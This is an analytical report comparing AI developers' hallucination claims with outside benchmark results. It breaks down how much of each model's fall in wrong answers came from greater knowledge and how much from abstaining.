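Open-weight models have published parameter counts, so the link between size and recall can be checked more directly than for closed models. Moonshot kept its models at 1 trillion parameters from Kimi K2 to K2.6, and the accuracy of the reasoning versions rose only from 30% to 33%. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, reached 46%. Within the original Qwen3 family, also with reasoning, accuracy rises from 5.5% at 0.6 billion parameters to 15.0% at 14 billion and 18.4% at 235 billion. The hallucination rates at those sizes are 92%, 75% and 77%, so the largest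 model was no more cautious than the 14-billion model.

DeepSeek V4 Flash fits the pattern less well. It has 284 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as V3.2, yet its accuracy is three or four points higher. Flash declined to answer fewer questions, and its extra guesses could account for most of the difference. But a model so much smaller should have scored well below V3.2, so DeepSeek must have improved something other than size, perhaps the training data.

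Open weights do not reveal a model's training data. Alibaba published Qwen3's parameters but not its training text, so nobody outside the company can search that text for SimpleQA's questions. A few developers publish both. OLMo-7B, one of the models in Jung and Gonen's study, was trained on Dolma, the public collection they searched to check that the concepts they invented did not already exist.

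## Developers' claims against outside measurements

When outsiders rerun closed-book tests, they usually get results within a few points of the developers' own, and they have confirmed the largest changes. OpenAI's claims about errors in ChatGPT are harder to check. Several describe reductions of a third or more, but OpenAI often measured these with search switched on, or on conversations in which an earlier model had made a mistake. OpenAI made such claims for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but on AA-Omniscience, wrong answers rose with GPT-5.2 and barely fell with GPT-5.4.

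### GPT-4o's two error rates

In 2024, Wei and colleagues reported that GPT-4o got 60.8% of SimpleQA questions wrong. A year later, in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported 52% for GPT-4o on the same test, also without search.

Both figures can be right, because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o between them and retests older models using their latest versions. Google's results match the older figure. Haas and colleagues got an F-score of 38.4 for GPT-4o on the original SimpleQA questions, the same score Wei and colleagues had published. The results in the GPT-5 system card work out to an F-score of 44.9.

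GPT-5's apparent progress depends on the baseline. Its fast version, gpt-5-main, got 47% wrong, 14 points lower than GPT-4o's 2024 figure but only five points lower than its 2025 figure. OpenAI's published comparison used the 2025 figure.

OpenAI's figures for its private tests also change, and outsiders can't find out why. In April 2025, OpenAI reported a 48% error rate for o4-mini on PersonQA. Four months later, in the gpt-oss model card, it listed 36.1% for the same model, with accuracy still at about 36%. The model had apparently declined to answer 28% of the questions, up from 16%, but the card's section on hallucinations doesn't mention the change.

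### Google's reruns of GPT-5 and o3

OpenAI described GPT-5's improvement over o3 on SimpleQA as slight, with wrong answers falling from 46% to 40%. Haas and colleagues found that wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 43.7% on SimpleQA Verified. That test has only 1,000 questions, so chance could account for much of the drop they measured, but the two results do not conflict.

Developers' and outside measurements differ more in the scores they report than in the trend they show. The next table compares F-scores on the original 4,326 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the gaps. OpenAI's scores are calculated from its published percentages, and Google's from the scores and differences that Haas and colleagues list.

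| Model | OpenAI, earlier figures | OpenAI, August 2025 | Google's rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 44.9 | 38.4 |
| o3 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| o4-mini | 20.1 | 24.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5 | – | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | – | 29.7 | 23.5 |

For GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, Google's scores are within a point of OpenAI's earlier figures, while OpenAI's August figures are four to seven points higher. Newer versions of those models could explain the difference, but not easily for GPT-5, which had only just come out. OpenAI probably ran GPT-5 at a higher reasoning effort than the standard setting Google used, although a different prompt or grader could also have raised the score. Kalai and colleagues, a team that includes OpenAI researchers, later got 49% accuracy for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, closer to Google's 50.9% on the cleaned set than to OpenAI's 55%.

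OpenAI's August scores are higher for both old and new models, so the comparisons between models mostly still hold. Google's results also confirm the biggest change OpenAI reported. OpenAI measured error rates of 75% for o4-mini and 26% for GPT-5 mini, and Google measured 73.5% and 23.1% for the same models.

### What OpenAI measured in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can search the web by default, so tests with search are closer to most people's experience than SimpleQA is. For GPT-5's launch, OpenAI ran its models with browsing on, using prompts representative of real conversations, and used another model with web access to check the replies for factual errors. OpenAI reported that the share of false claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and that 78% fewer replies contained a major error.

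The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's system card gives the rates behind these percentages. The share of false claims fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, and the share of replies with a major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. Correct claims per reply also fell slightly, from 7.7 to 7.2. These figures imply that false claims per reply fell by more than two-thirds, from about 1.1 to 0.3, which outweighs the small loss of correct claims.

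The absolute rates are less certain than the comparison between models, provided the grader was equally strict with each model. OpenAI's grader agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI says that in most of the disputed cases it inspected, the grader had caught errors that the people missed. On typical claims, a grader that approved everything would probably have agreed with people more than 75% of the time, so the sample presumably contained many doubtful claims.

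OpenAI also claimed that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 in long answers, with or without browsing. That is accurate, but o3 was an unusually weak baseline, and much of the improvement undid a problem that o3 had introduced. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* also includes GPT-4o. If the bars follow the order of the legend, 24.2% of the claims in o3's biographies were false, compared with 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.6% for GPT-4o. On the two other sets of prompts, GPT-4o did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking.

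GPT-5 mini's biographies were as accurate as the full model's, although it answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. A low error rate in long answers therefore doesn't require much knowledge of obscure facts. Search narrows the differences between models further. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, read the same way, shows rates for biographies of 5.7% for o3 and 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking.

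ChatGPT's default model soon lost its small advantage over GPT-4o in answering factual questions from memory. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers an October update meant to improve replies to people in distress. After the update, the model's SimpleQA accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its error rate rose from 49% to 52%. The new figures match those OpenAI had published for GPT-4o in August.

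### Claims for later models

OpenAI made similar claims for its later models in *Introducing GPT-5.2* and *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Two news reports, VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* and Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, cover its claims about the Instant models, which are built for quick replies. The last column of the table gives wrong answers as a share of all questions, first for the older model and then for the newer one.

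| Models compared | OpenAI's claim | Test conditions | Wrong on AA-Omniscience v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 | 30% fewer replies with errors | ChatGPT queries, search on, maximum effort | 32% → 45% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant and its predecessor | 26.8% fewer hallucinations with search, 19.7% without | Medicine, finance and law | – |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false | Prompts on which users had flagged errors | 45% → about 44% |
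| GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer false claims | High-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance | – |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors | Conversations in which users had reported an error | 37% → 19% |

The claim that GPT-5.2 gives 30% fewer replies with errors is the closest to an overstatement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) concludes from a similar test that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better, a much weaker claim. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites Mashable's report of the average rates in OpenAI's documentation, which were 16.8% for GPT-5, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2, apparently without browsing. The relative reduction from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is 14%, about half that in the launch post.

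Outside tests show that GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-5, but not that it was better than GPT-5.1. Without search, the average hallucination rate on *HalluHard*, the test of difficult conversations, fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, both in reasoning mode. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1.

When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.1 still tried to answer about 34% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time. GPT-5.2's rate rose to 88.8% when the prompt set a strict format, such as "only output an integer". OpenAI says the model put following instructions ahead of abstaining. Models tested on AA-Omniscience are also told to give only the answer, so the same behavior may have produced some of the extra guesses there.

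OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five subject areas, including legal and regulatory questions. In *HalluHard*'s conversations about legal cases, the same model's rate was 35.6% with search and 33.5% without. Both results can be true, because the two tests define their rates differently and *HalluHard* is difficult by design. But the model's error rate on hard legal questions is probably not below 1%.

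GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its whole replies were only 18% less likely to contain an error. Someone who relies on a whole reply therefore benefits less than the claim-level figure suggests. For example, if each reply makes ten claims, 12% of claims are false and errors occur independently, about 72% of replies contain an error. Cutting the share of false claims by a third, to 8%, reduces the share of replies with an error by only 22%, to 57%.

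Flagged prompts tend to favour the newer model, but when GPT-6 Astra improved on them, its wrong answers on AA-Omniscience also halved. Testing on flagged prompts can therefore detect a real improvement, though it can't measure how large that improvement is in ordinary use.

There is no close outside check on OpenAI's claims about its Instant models, because the AA-Omniscience results for GPT-5.5 are for its reasoning version. The figures for GPT-5.3 Instant are still useful, because OpenAI reported results with and without search. The improvement was smaller without search, when the model answered from memory.

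### Two academic tests

Academic researchers have less money for testing than Artificial Analysis or Google, but they have no model to sell. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to briefly describe random subjects from Wikidata and include three specific details about each. For example, they asked for about 200 words on Robin Williams, including his occupation, place of birth and children. Each model answered 150 questions in each of ten runs. A program writes new questions each time, so a developer can't train a model on the answer key.

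An automated grader first checks whether the reply resembles the subject's Wikipedia description. If it does, the grader checks the three details and counts a missing detail as wrong. The accuracy score adjusts for difficulty and gives partial credit for abstaining.

| Model on KGHaluBench | Weighted accuracy | Abstained | Replies about the wrong thing | Details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
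| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.6% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 2.0% | 14.2% | 27.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 52.9% | 0.6% | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.7% | 36.9% | 10.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.6% | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.1% | 0.4% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 235B (July update) | 44.9% | 7.9% | 21.5% | 41.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29.5% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 52.3% |

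GPT-5 mini declined half the questions here, close to the 52% it declined in OpenAI's SimpleQA results, so its tendency to decline isn't limited to trivia. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b declined 56% here but only about 2% of SimpleQA in OpenAI's model card, where it got 91.4% wrong. How often it guesses evidently depends on how the question is put.

Qwen3's result was worse than Kimi K2's, which is further evidence against Alibaba's claim of 54.3% on SimpleQA. Kimi K2 scored only 31% on SimpleQA, so Qwen3 should have beaten it if the update had taught the model many more facts of the kind found on Wikipedia.

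KGHaluBench has weaknesses of its own. An abstention earns one point out of three, so a model that declined every question would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models tested. The grader agreed with people 79% of the time on whether a reply described the right subject and 88% of the time on the details, so small differences between models mean little.

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), a much simpler test, software researcher Martin Monperrus asked models for his own biography and counted the mistakes. He is not famous, and he knows the right answers. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 made no errors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o made two each, o4-mini made seven, and Grok 4 made nine, including invented awards and an interest in photography. These results point the same way as OpenAI's claims, even for GPT-5.2, where AA-Omniscience points the other way.

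However, one biography, requested once from each model, is very thin evidence. GPT-4o mini also made no errors, although it got 90.5% of SimpleQA questions wrong. GPT-5 nano made none either, but its reply was the shortest, about an eighth as long as that of gpt-oss-20b, which made at least ten errors. A model can avoid mistakes by leaving things out, as in OpenAI's tests of long answers.

Monperrus's most useful result may be his comparison of graders. He gave five models a list of the known false statements and asked which ones appeared in each biography. GPT-4o mini found 34% of them, but three-quarters of the statements it flagged were not in the biographies. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5%, with almost no false alarms. Changing the grader could therefore change the measured hallucination rate substantially, even on this task, which is fairly easy compared with finding errors without a list.

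### Anthropic's and Google's claims

Anthropic's account of how its models improved agrees with outside results. The company said Opus 4.8 improved mainly by declining to answer more often and Mythos 5 by giving more right answers, and Artificial Analysis found the same pattern in Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The two sets of results are not fully independent, because Anthropic's tests include public questions from Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark. The scores themselves agree less closely. Mythos 5.1's net score on those public questions in Anthropic's test was 14 points higher than Fable 5.1's on the full benchmark.

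At launch, Google claimed that Gemini 4 Argon outperforms "other frontier models". An audit by The Stochastic Parrot found that Argon came first outright in 13 of the 19 rows in Google's comparison table, tied in one and trailed in five. Google had produced Argon's score in ten of the rows. The audit found an outside check for one headline claim, that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, a general ranking. Argon scored 68.90 on that index, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04, but Google's chart did not include Sonnet 5.5.

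Google's claim is true for facts from memory only by some measures. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Argon gave a tenth as many wrong answers as Claude Fable 5.1 but also 20 fewer right answers per hundred questions, and the two models had the same net score.

Haas and colleagues work at Google, so they are outside testers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but not of Gemini. The best check on Google's figures comes from Kalai and colleagues, who work at a rival company. They found that Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the original SimpleQA right, while Google reported 72.1% for it on SimpleQA Verified.

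Artificial Analysis doesn't compete with the developers, but as a company it benefits from rankings that attract attention and from good relations with the firms it ranks. There is no sign that this has biased its results. However, it keeps most of its questions private, so readers have to trust its results much as they would those of a developer's unpublished test.

### Whether developers overstated progress

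On closed-book tests, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have mostly reported their results fairly. Outside testers confirmed that Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate and that GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.8 were more cautious. Alibaba's SimpleQA score for Qwen3 is the clear exception.

OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT are probably accurate for the conditions it tested, but its headline percentages overstate the progress users could expect when a model answers from memory. The company compared GPT-5 with o3 on long answers, although GPT-4o had done about as well as GPT-5. It advertised that GPT-5.2 gave 30% fewer replies with errors, but the model's system card supported only a slight improvement. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI kept announcing fewer hallucinations while its models left fewer and fewer AA-Omniscience questions unanswered.

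## How much came from knowledge and how much from abstention

The largest drops in wrong answers from one model to the next came mostly from abstention, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. Over longer periods, the shares due to knowledge and abstention vary by developer. Between early 2025 and autumn 2026, higher accuracy accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in OpenAI's error rate on AA-Omniscience, but only about an eighth of the fall in Google's. Anthropic's models became more accurate but also guessed more, which offset most of the reduction in wrong answers.

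### A formula for the two parts

The AA hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model misses. With accuracy *A* and AA rate *h*, both written as fractions, the error rate is

*E* = (1 − *A*) × *h*

Errors fall if *A* rises or *h* falls. When both happen at once, the share of the drop attributed to each depends on which change is calculated first. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.6 Terra had an accuracy (*A*) of 42.3% and an AA rate (*h*) of 89.4%, so it gave wrong answers to 51.6% of the questions. GPT-6.1 Terra had an accuracy of 47.6% and an AA rate of 34.5%, so it gave wrong answers to 18.1%.

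Suppose the AA rate fell first, while accuracy stayed at 42.3%. That would remove 31.7 wrong answers per hundred questions. The gain in accuracy would then remove only 1.8 more, because the model would already be declining most of the questions it couldn't answer. In the opposite order, accuracy would remove 4.7 and the lower AA rate 28.8. Neither order has a better claim, so it is reasonable to average them:

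Δ*E* = Δ*h* × mean(1 − *A*) − Δ*A* × mean(*h*)

The part with Δ*h* reflects willingness to guess, and the part with Δ*A* reflects knowledge, with some reservations. For Terra they are

Guessing: (0.345 − 0.894) × (0.577 + 0.524)/2 = −0.302

Accuracy: −(0.476 − 0.423) × (0.894 + 0.345)/2 = −0.033

Of the 33.5-point fall in errors, about 30 points came from less guessing and three from higher accuracy.

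A different reasoning setting for the older model would not have produced this change. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, lists Artificial Analysis's results for the model at six reasoning settings on its page *GPT-5.6 Terra*. The model gave 64 wrong answers per hundred questions with reasoning off and 52 at maximum effort. Its AA rate was at least 89% at every setting.

### Ten pairs of models

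The next table shows the formula applied to ten pairs, with both members of each pair tested on the same version of the same test. The last two columns are in percentage points, and a minus sign means fewer wrong answers.

| Models | Test | Wrong answers | Due to guessing | Due to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.5 | SimpleQA | 60.8% → 37.1% | +0.3 | −24.0 |
| o1 → o3 | PersonQA | 16% → 33% | +23.6 | −6.6 |
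| o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 75% → 26% | −50.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1 | 32.3% → 45.2% | +17.3 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | AA-Omniscience v1 | 53.3% → 40.1% | +1.9 | −15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | AA-Omniscience v1 | 40.1% → 22.3% | −18.2 | +0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | AA-Omniscience v1 | 63.9% → 24.9% | −40.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Fable 5 | AA-Omniscience v1 | 33.3% → 22.3% | +0.4 | −11.4 |
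| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience v1 | 37.4% → 18.9% | −16.0 | −2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra → GPT-6.1 Terra | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 51.6% → 18.1% | −30.2 | −3.3 |

In most pairs, either knowledge or abstention accounts for far more of the change than the other. Developers seem to have made models more knowledgeable in some releases and more cautious in others, and seldom to have improved both greatly at once.

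How much an extra right answer reduces errors depends on how often the model guesses. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 guessed at nearly everything they didn't know, so each extra right answer meant one fewer wrong answer. Fable 5 gave 18 more right answers than Opus 4.6, but these account for only 11 fewer wrong ones, because the Claude models declined or partly answered over a third of the questions they missed. At Gemini 4 Argon's AA rate of about 4%, it would take about 25 more right answers to get one fewer wrong answer. More knowledge would make such a model more useful but would barely reduce its errors.

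Small differences between published figures barely change these results. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed Opus 4.6 at 46.4% accuracy and an AA rate of 61.3%, both slightly below the figures used in the table. Using their figures instead changes each part by less than a point.

The choice of test matters more. On AA-Omniscience, the same list reports an accuracy of 24.6% and an AA rate of 80.1% for o4-mini, and 24.0% and 54.1% for GPT-5 mini, both at high effort. Wrong answers therefore fell from 60 to 41 per hundred questions, less than half the drop on SimpleQA, and again entirely because GPT-5 mini abstained more often. The drop may be smaller partly because the AA-Omniscience prompt had already made o4-mini more cautious. The effort setting also matters, since GPT-5 mini gave only 33 wrong answers per hundred at medium effort.

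### From early 2025 to 2026

Comparing each developer's leading model from around the start of 2025 with one from 2026 gives a different result. All figures are for version 1 of AA-Omniscience.

| Models | Wrong answers | Due to guessing | Due to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 → GPT-6 Astra | 45.2% → 18.9% | −9.3 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 4 Argon | 53.3% → 7.5% | −40.2 | −5.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) → Claude Fable 5 | 27.7% → 22.3% | +13.4 | −18.9 |
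| DeepSeek R1 → DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.0% → 53.3% | +2.8 | −11.5 |

Artificial Analysis changed its grader during this period, so the rows are less exact than they look. But the AA rates listed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at different dates differ by only about 1.5 points, far too little to change the pattern.

Higher accuracy reduced errors for all four developers. The effect of guessing on errors ranged from a fall of 40 points at Google to a rise of 13 at Anthropic, so guessing explains most of the difference between the developers.

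Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the AA rate fell abruptly from 92% to 51% with Astra. Much of that drop reversed an earlier rise from o1's 69%, as the models in between guessed more. Over the full period, greater accuracy did more than greater caution to reduce wrong answers, which is consistent with OpenAI's result.

For Claude, too, the split between guessing and accuracy depends on whether the comparison includes intermediate models. Less guessing removed 12.2 wrong answers per hundred between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but more guessing added 10.5 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Adding up the steps attributes about two points of the total fall to guessing and nine to accuracy. Comparing Opus 4.6 directly with Fable 5 gives the same total, but attributes a fall of 11.4 to accuracy and a rise of 0.4 to guessing, and doesn't show that guessing fell and then rose.

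### Accuracy is not the same as stored knowledge

The formula describes how the answers changed, but not why. Its main weakness is that accuracy falls when a model declines a question it could have answered. GPT-5 mini's SimpleQA accuracy rose by about six points when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. The formula counts this as a gain in accuracy that removed 3.6 wrong answers per hundred, although only the instruction had changed.

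Reasoning has a similar effect. According to OpenRouter's figures, moving GPT-5.6 Terra from no reasoning to maximum effort cut its errors by about 13 points. Nine of those points came from higher accuracy, even though the model's stored facts were the same. That is nearly three times the contribution from accuracy that the formula gives for the change from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra.

The accuracy part can therefore be too large if a model has become better at recalling facts it had already learned, or too small if it has learned new facts but abstains on some questions about them. It is probably too small for Argon, which did well on SimpleQA Verified.

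The guessing part doesn't measure only guessing, because the AA rate also falls when a model replaces wrong answers with partially correct ones. Partially correct answers are probably too rare to matter much. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined or partly answered only 3% of the questions, so it can't have partly answered more than that. The lowest attempt rate that Jackson and colleagues reported at launch, almost certainly Claude 4.5 Haiku's, implies that about 4% of that model's answers were partial.

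### Telling selective abstention from blanket refusal

A fall in the AA rate is an improvement only if the model mostly withholds wrong answers. A model that declined questions at random would lose right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so its accuracy on the questions it still attempted would not change. If GPT-5.6 Terra had cut its wrong answers to 18.1% by declining at random, its right answers would have dropped from 42.3% to 14.8%, whereas GPT-6.1 Terra got 47.6% right.

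Excluding partial answers, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 45% to 72% between the two Terra models. It rose from 24% to 46% between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, from 58% to 71% between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and from 31% to 52% between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. None of these changes looks like the result of blanket refusal.

A rise in accuracy on attempted questions can mislead as a check for selective abstention, because greater knowledge also raises it. With GPT-4.5, this accuracy rose from 39% to 63%, though the model declined almost no questions. The rise is a sign of selective abstention only if total accuracy doesn't explain it.

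A better test is to force the model to answer. The tester runs the same model twice on the same questions, once letting it decline and once telling it to answer everything. The tester then compares the accuracy of the answers it gave in both runs with the accuracy of those it gave only when told to. If the model declined questions regardless of whether it knew the answer, the two groups would be equally accurate.

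Kalai and colleagues' 2026 trial allows an estimate of how often two models would have been right on questions they chose not to answer. When GPT-5 mini was free to abstain, 43% of its answers were right. When it was told to guess, only about 9% of the answers it added were right. Claude Opus 4.5 also tended to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong, and about a quarter of its added answers were right. The estimates for added answers assume that each model, when told to guess, repeated the answers it had given freely, which is unlikely to be true for every question.

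When both models had to guess, GPT-5 mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its slightly lower accuracy in the table of pairs is therefore probably because it withheld answers, not because it knew less.

If nobody has tested a model both with and without the option to decline, a weaker check is whether it declines more often as questions get harder, as a selective model should. Robertson and colleagues estimate difficulty in KGHaluBench from how well known a subject is, using evidence such as page views and links, and from how hard models usually find the details requested. In Sun and colleagues' 2023 test, GPT-4 declined more often as difficulty rose, but the answers it attempted were still less accurate on obscure subjects.

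### Accuracy at a given coverage

Coverage is the share of questions a model attempts. Comparing models at similar coverage removes much of the difference in how readily they guess. Comparing one model at two levels of coverage shows how well it withholds answers that would be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues' safeguard discards an answer if a second attempt disagrees with it. This gives two such points for each of four models on SimpleQA. The table is calculated from their rounded accuracy and net scores, so the last column is approximate, especially for Claude.

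| Model | Coverage | Accuracy on attempts | Discarded answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 72% → 87% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 53% → 75% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 51% → 71% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 55% → 63% | 23% |

All four models became somewhat or much more reliable without learning any new facts. Claude gained least, presumably because it had already withheld many of its doubtful answers. When GPT-5 and Claude attempted about the same share of questions, GPT-5 was right on 75% of its attempts and Claude on 63%. This suggests GPT-5 held more of these facts or was better at recognizing which ones it held.

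Zhao and colleagues' 2025 experiment added one sentence to the prompt telling GPT-5 to answer only if it was sure. The model attempted 56% of their SimpleQA sample and got 74% of those questions right. This was nearly the same result as having it answer every question twice, although the two experiments used different settings and samples.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1

On Artificial Analysis's version 1.1 test, Argon was right on roughly 96% of the questions it attempted and Fable 5.1 on roughly 76%, excluding partial answers. If Argon gave four partial answers per hundred questions, then with those included, about 89% of its attempts would be fully right and still only 4% would be wrong.

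Argon could not have achieved its result by refusing questions indiscriminately. If Fable 5.1 had declined questions at random until it gave as few wrong answers as Argon, it would have answered only 7% of all questions correctly, compared with Argon's 48%.

Argon answered about 51% of the questions and Fable about 91%, so the comparison doesn't show that Argon is better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly. Fable might also be right on nearly all of its attempts if it answered only the half of the questions where its confidence was highest.

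A model that abstains often can leave out many right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 51% of questions at medium effort and 63% at high effort, and about 78% of the net additional answers were right.

The same may be true of Argon. Making it answer the questions it declined would show how many of the answers it knew. If it got more than half of those questions right, it would be abstaining too often even under a rule that deducts a full point for each mistake.
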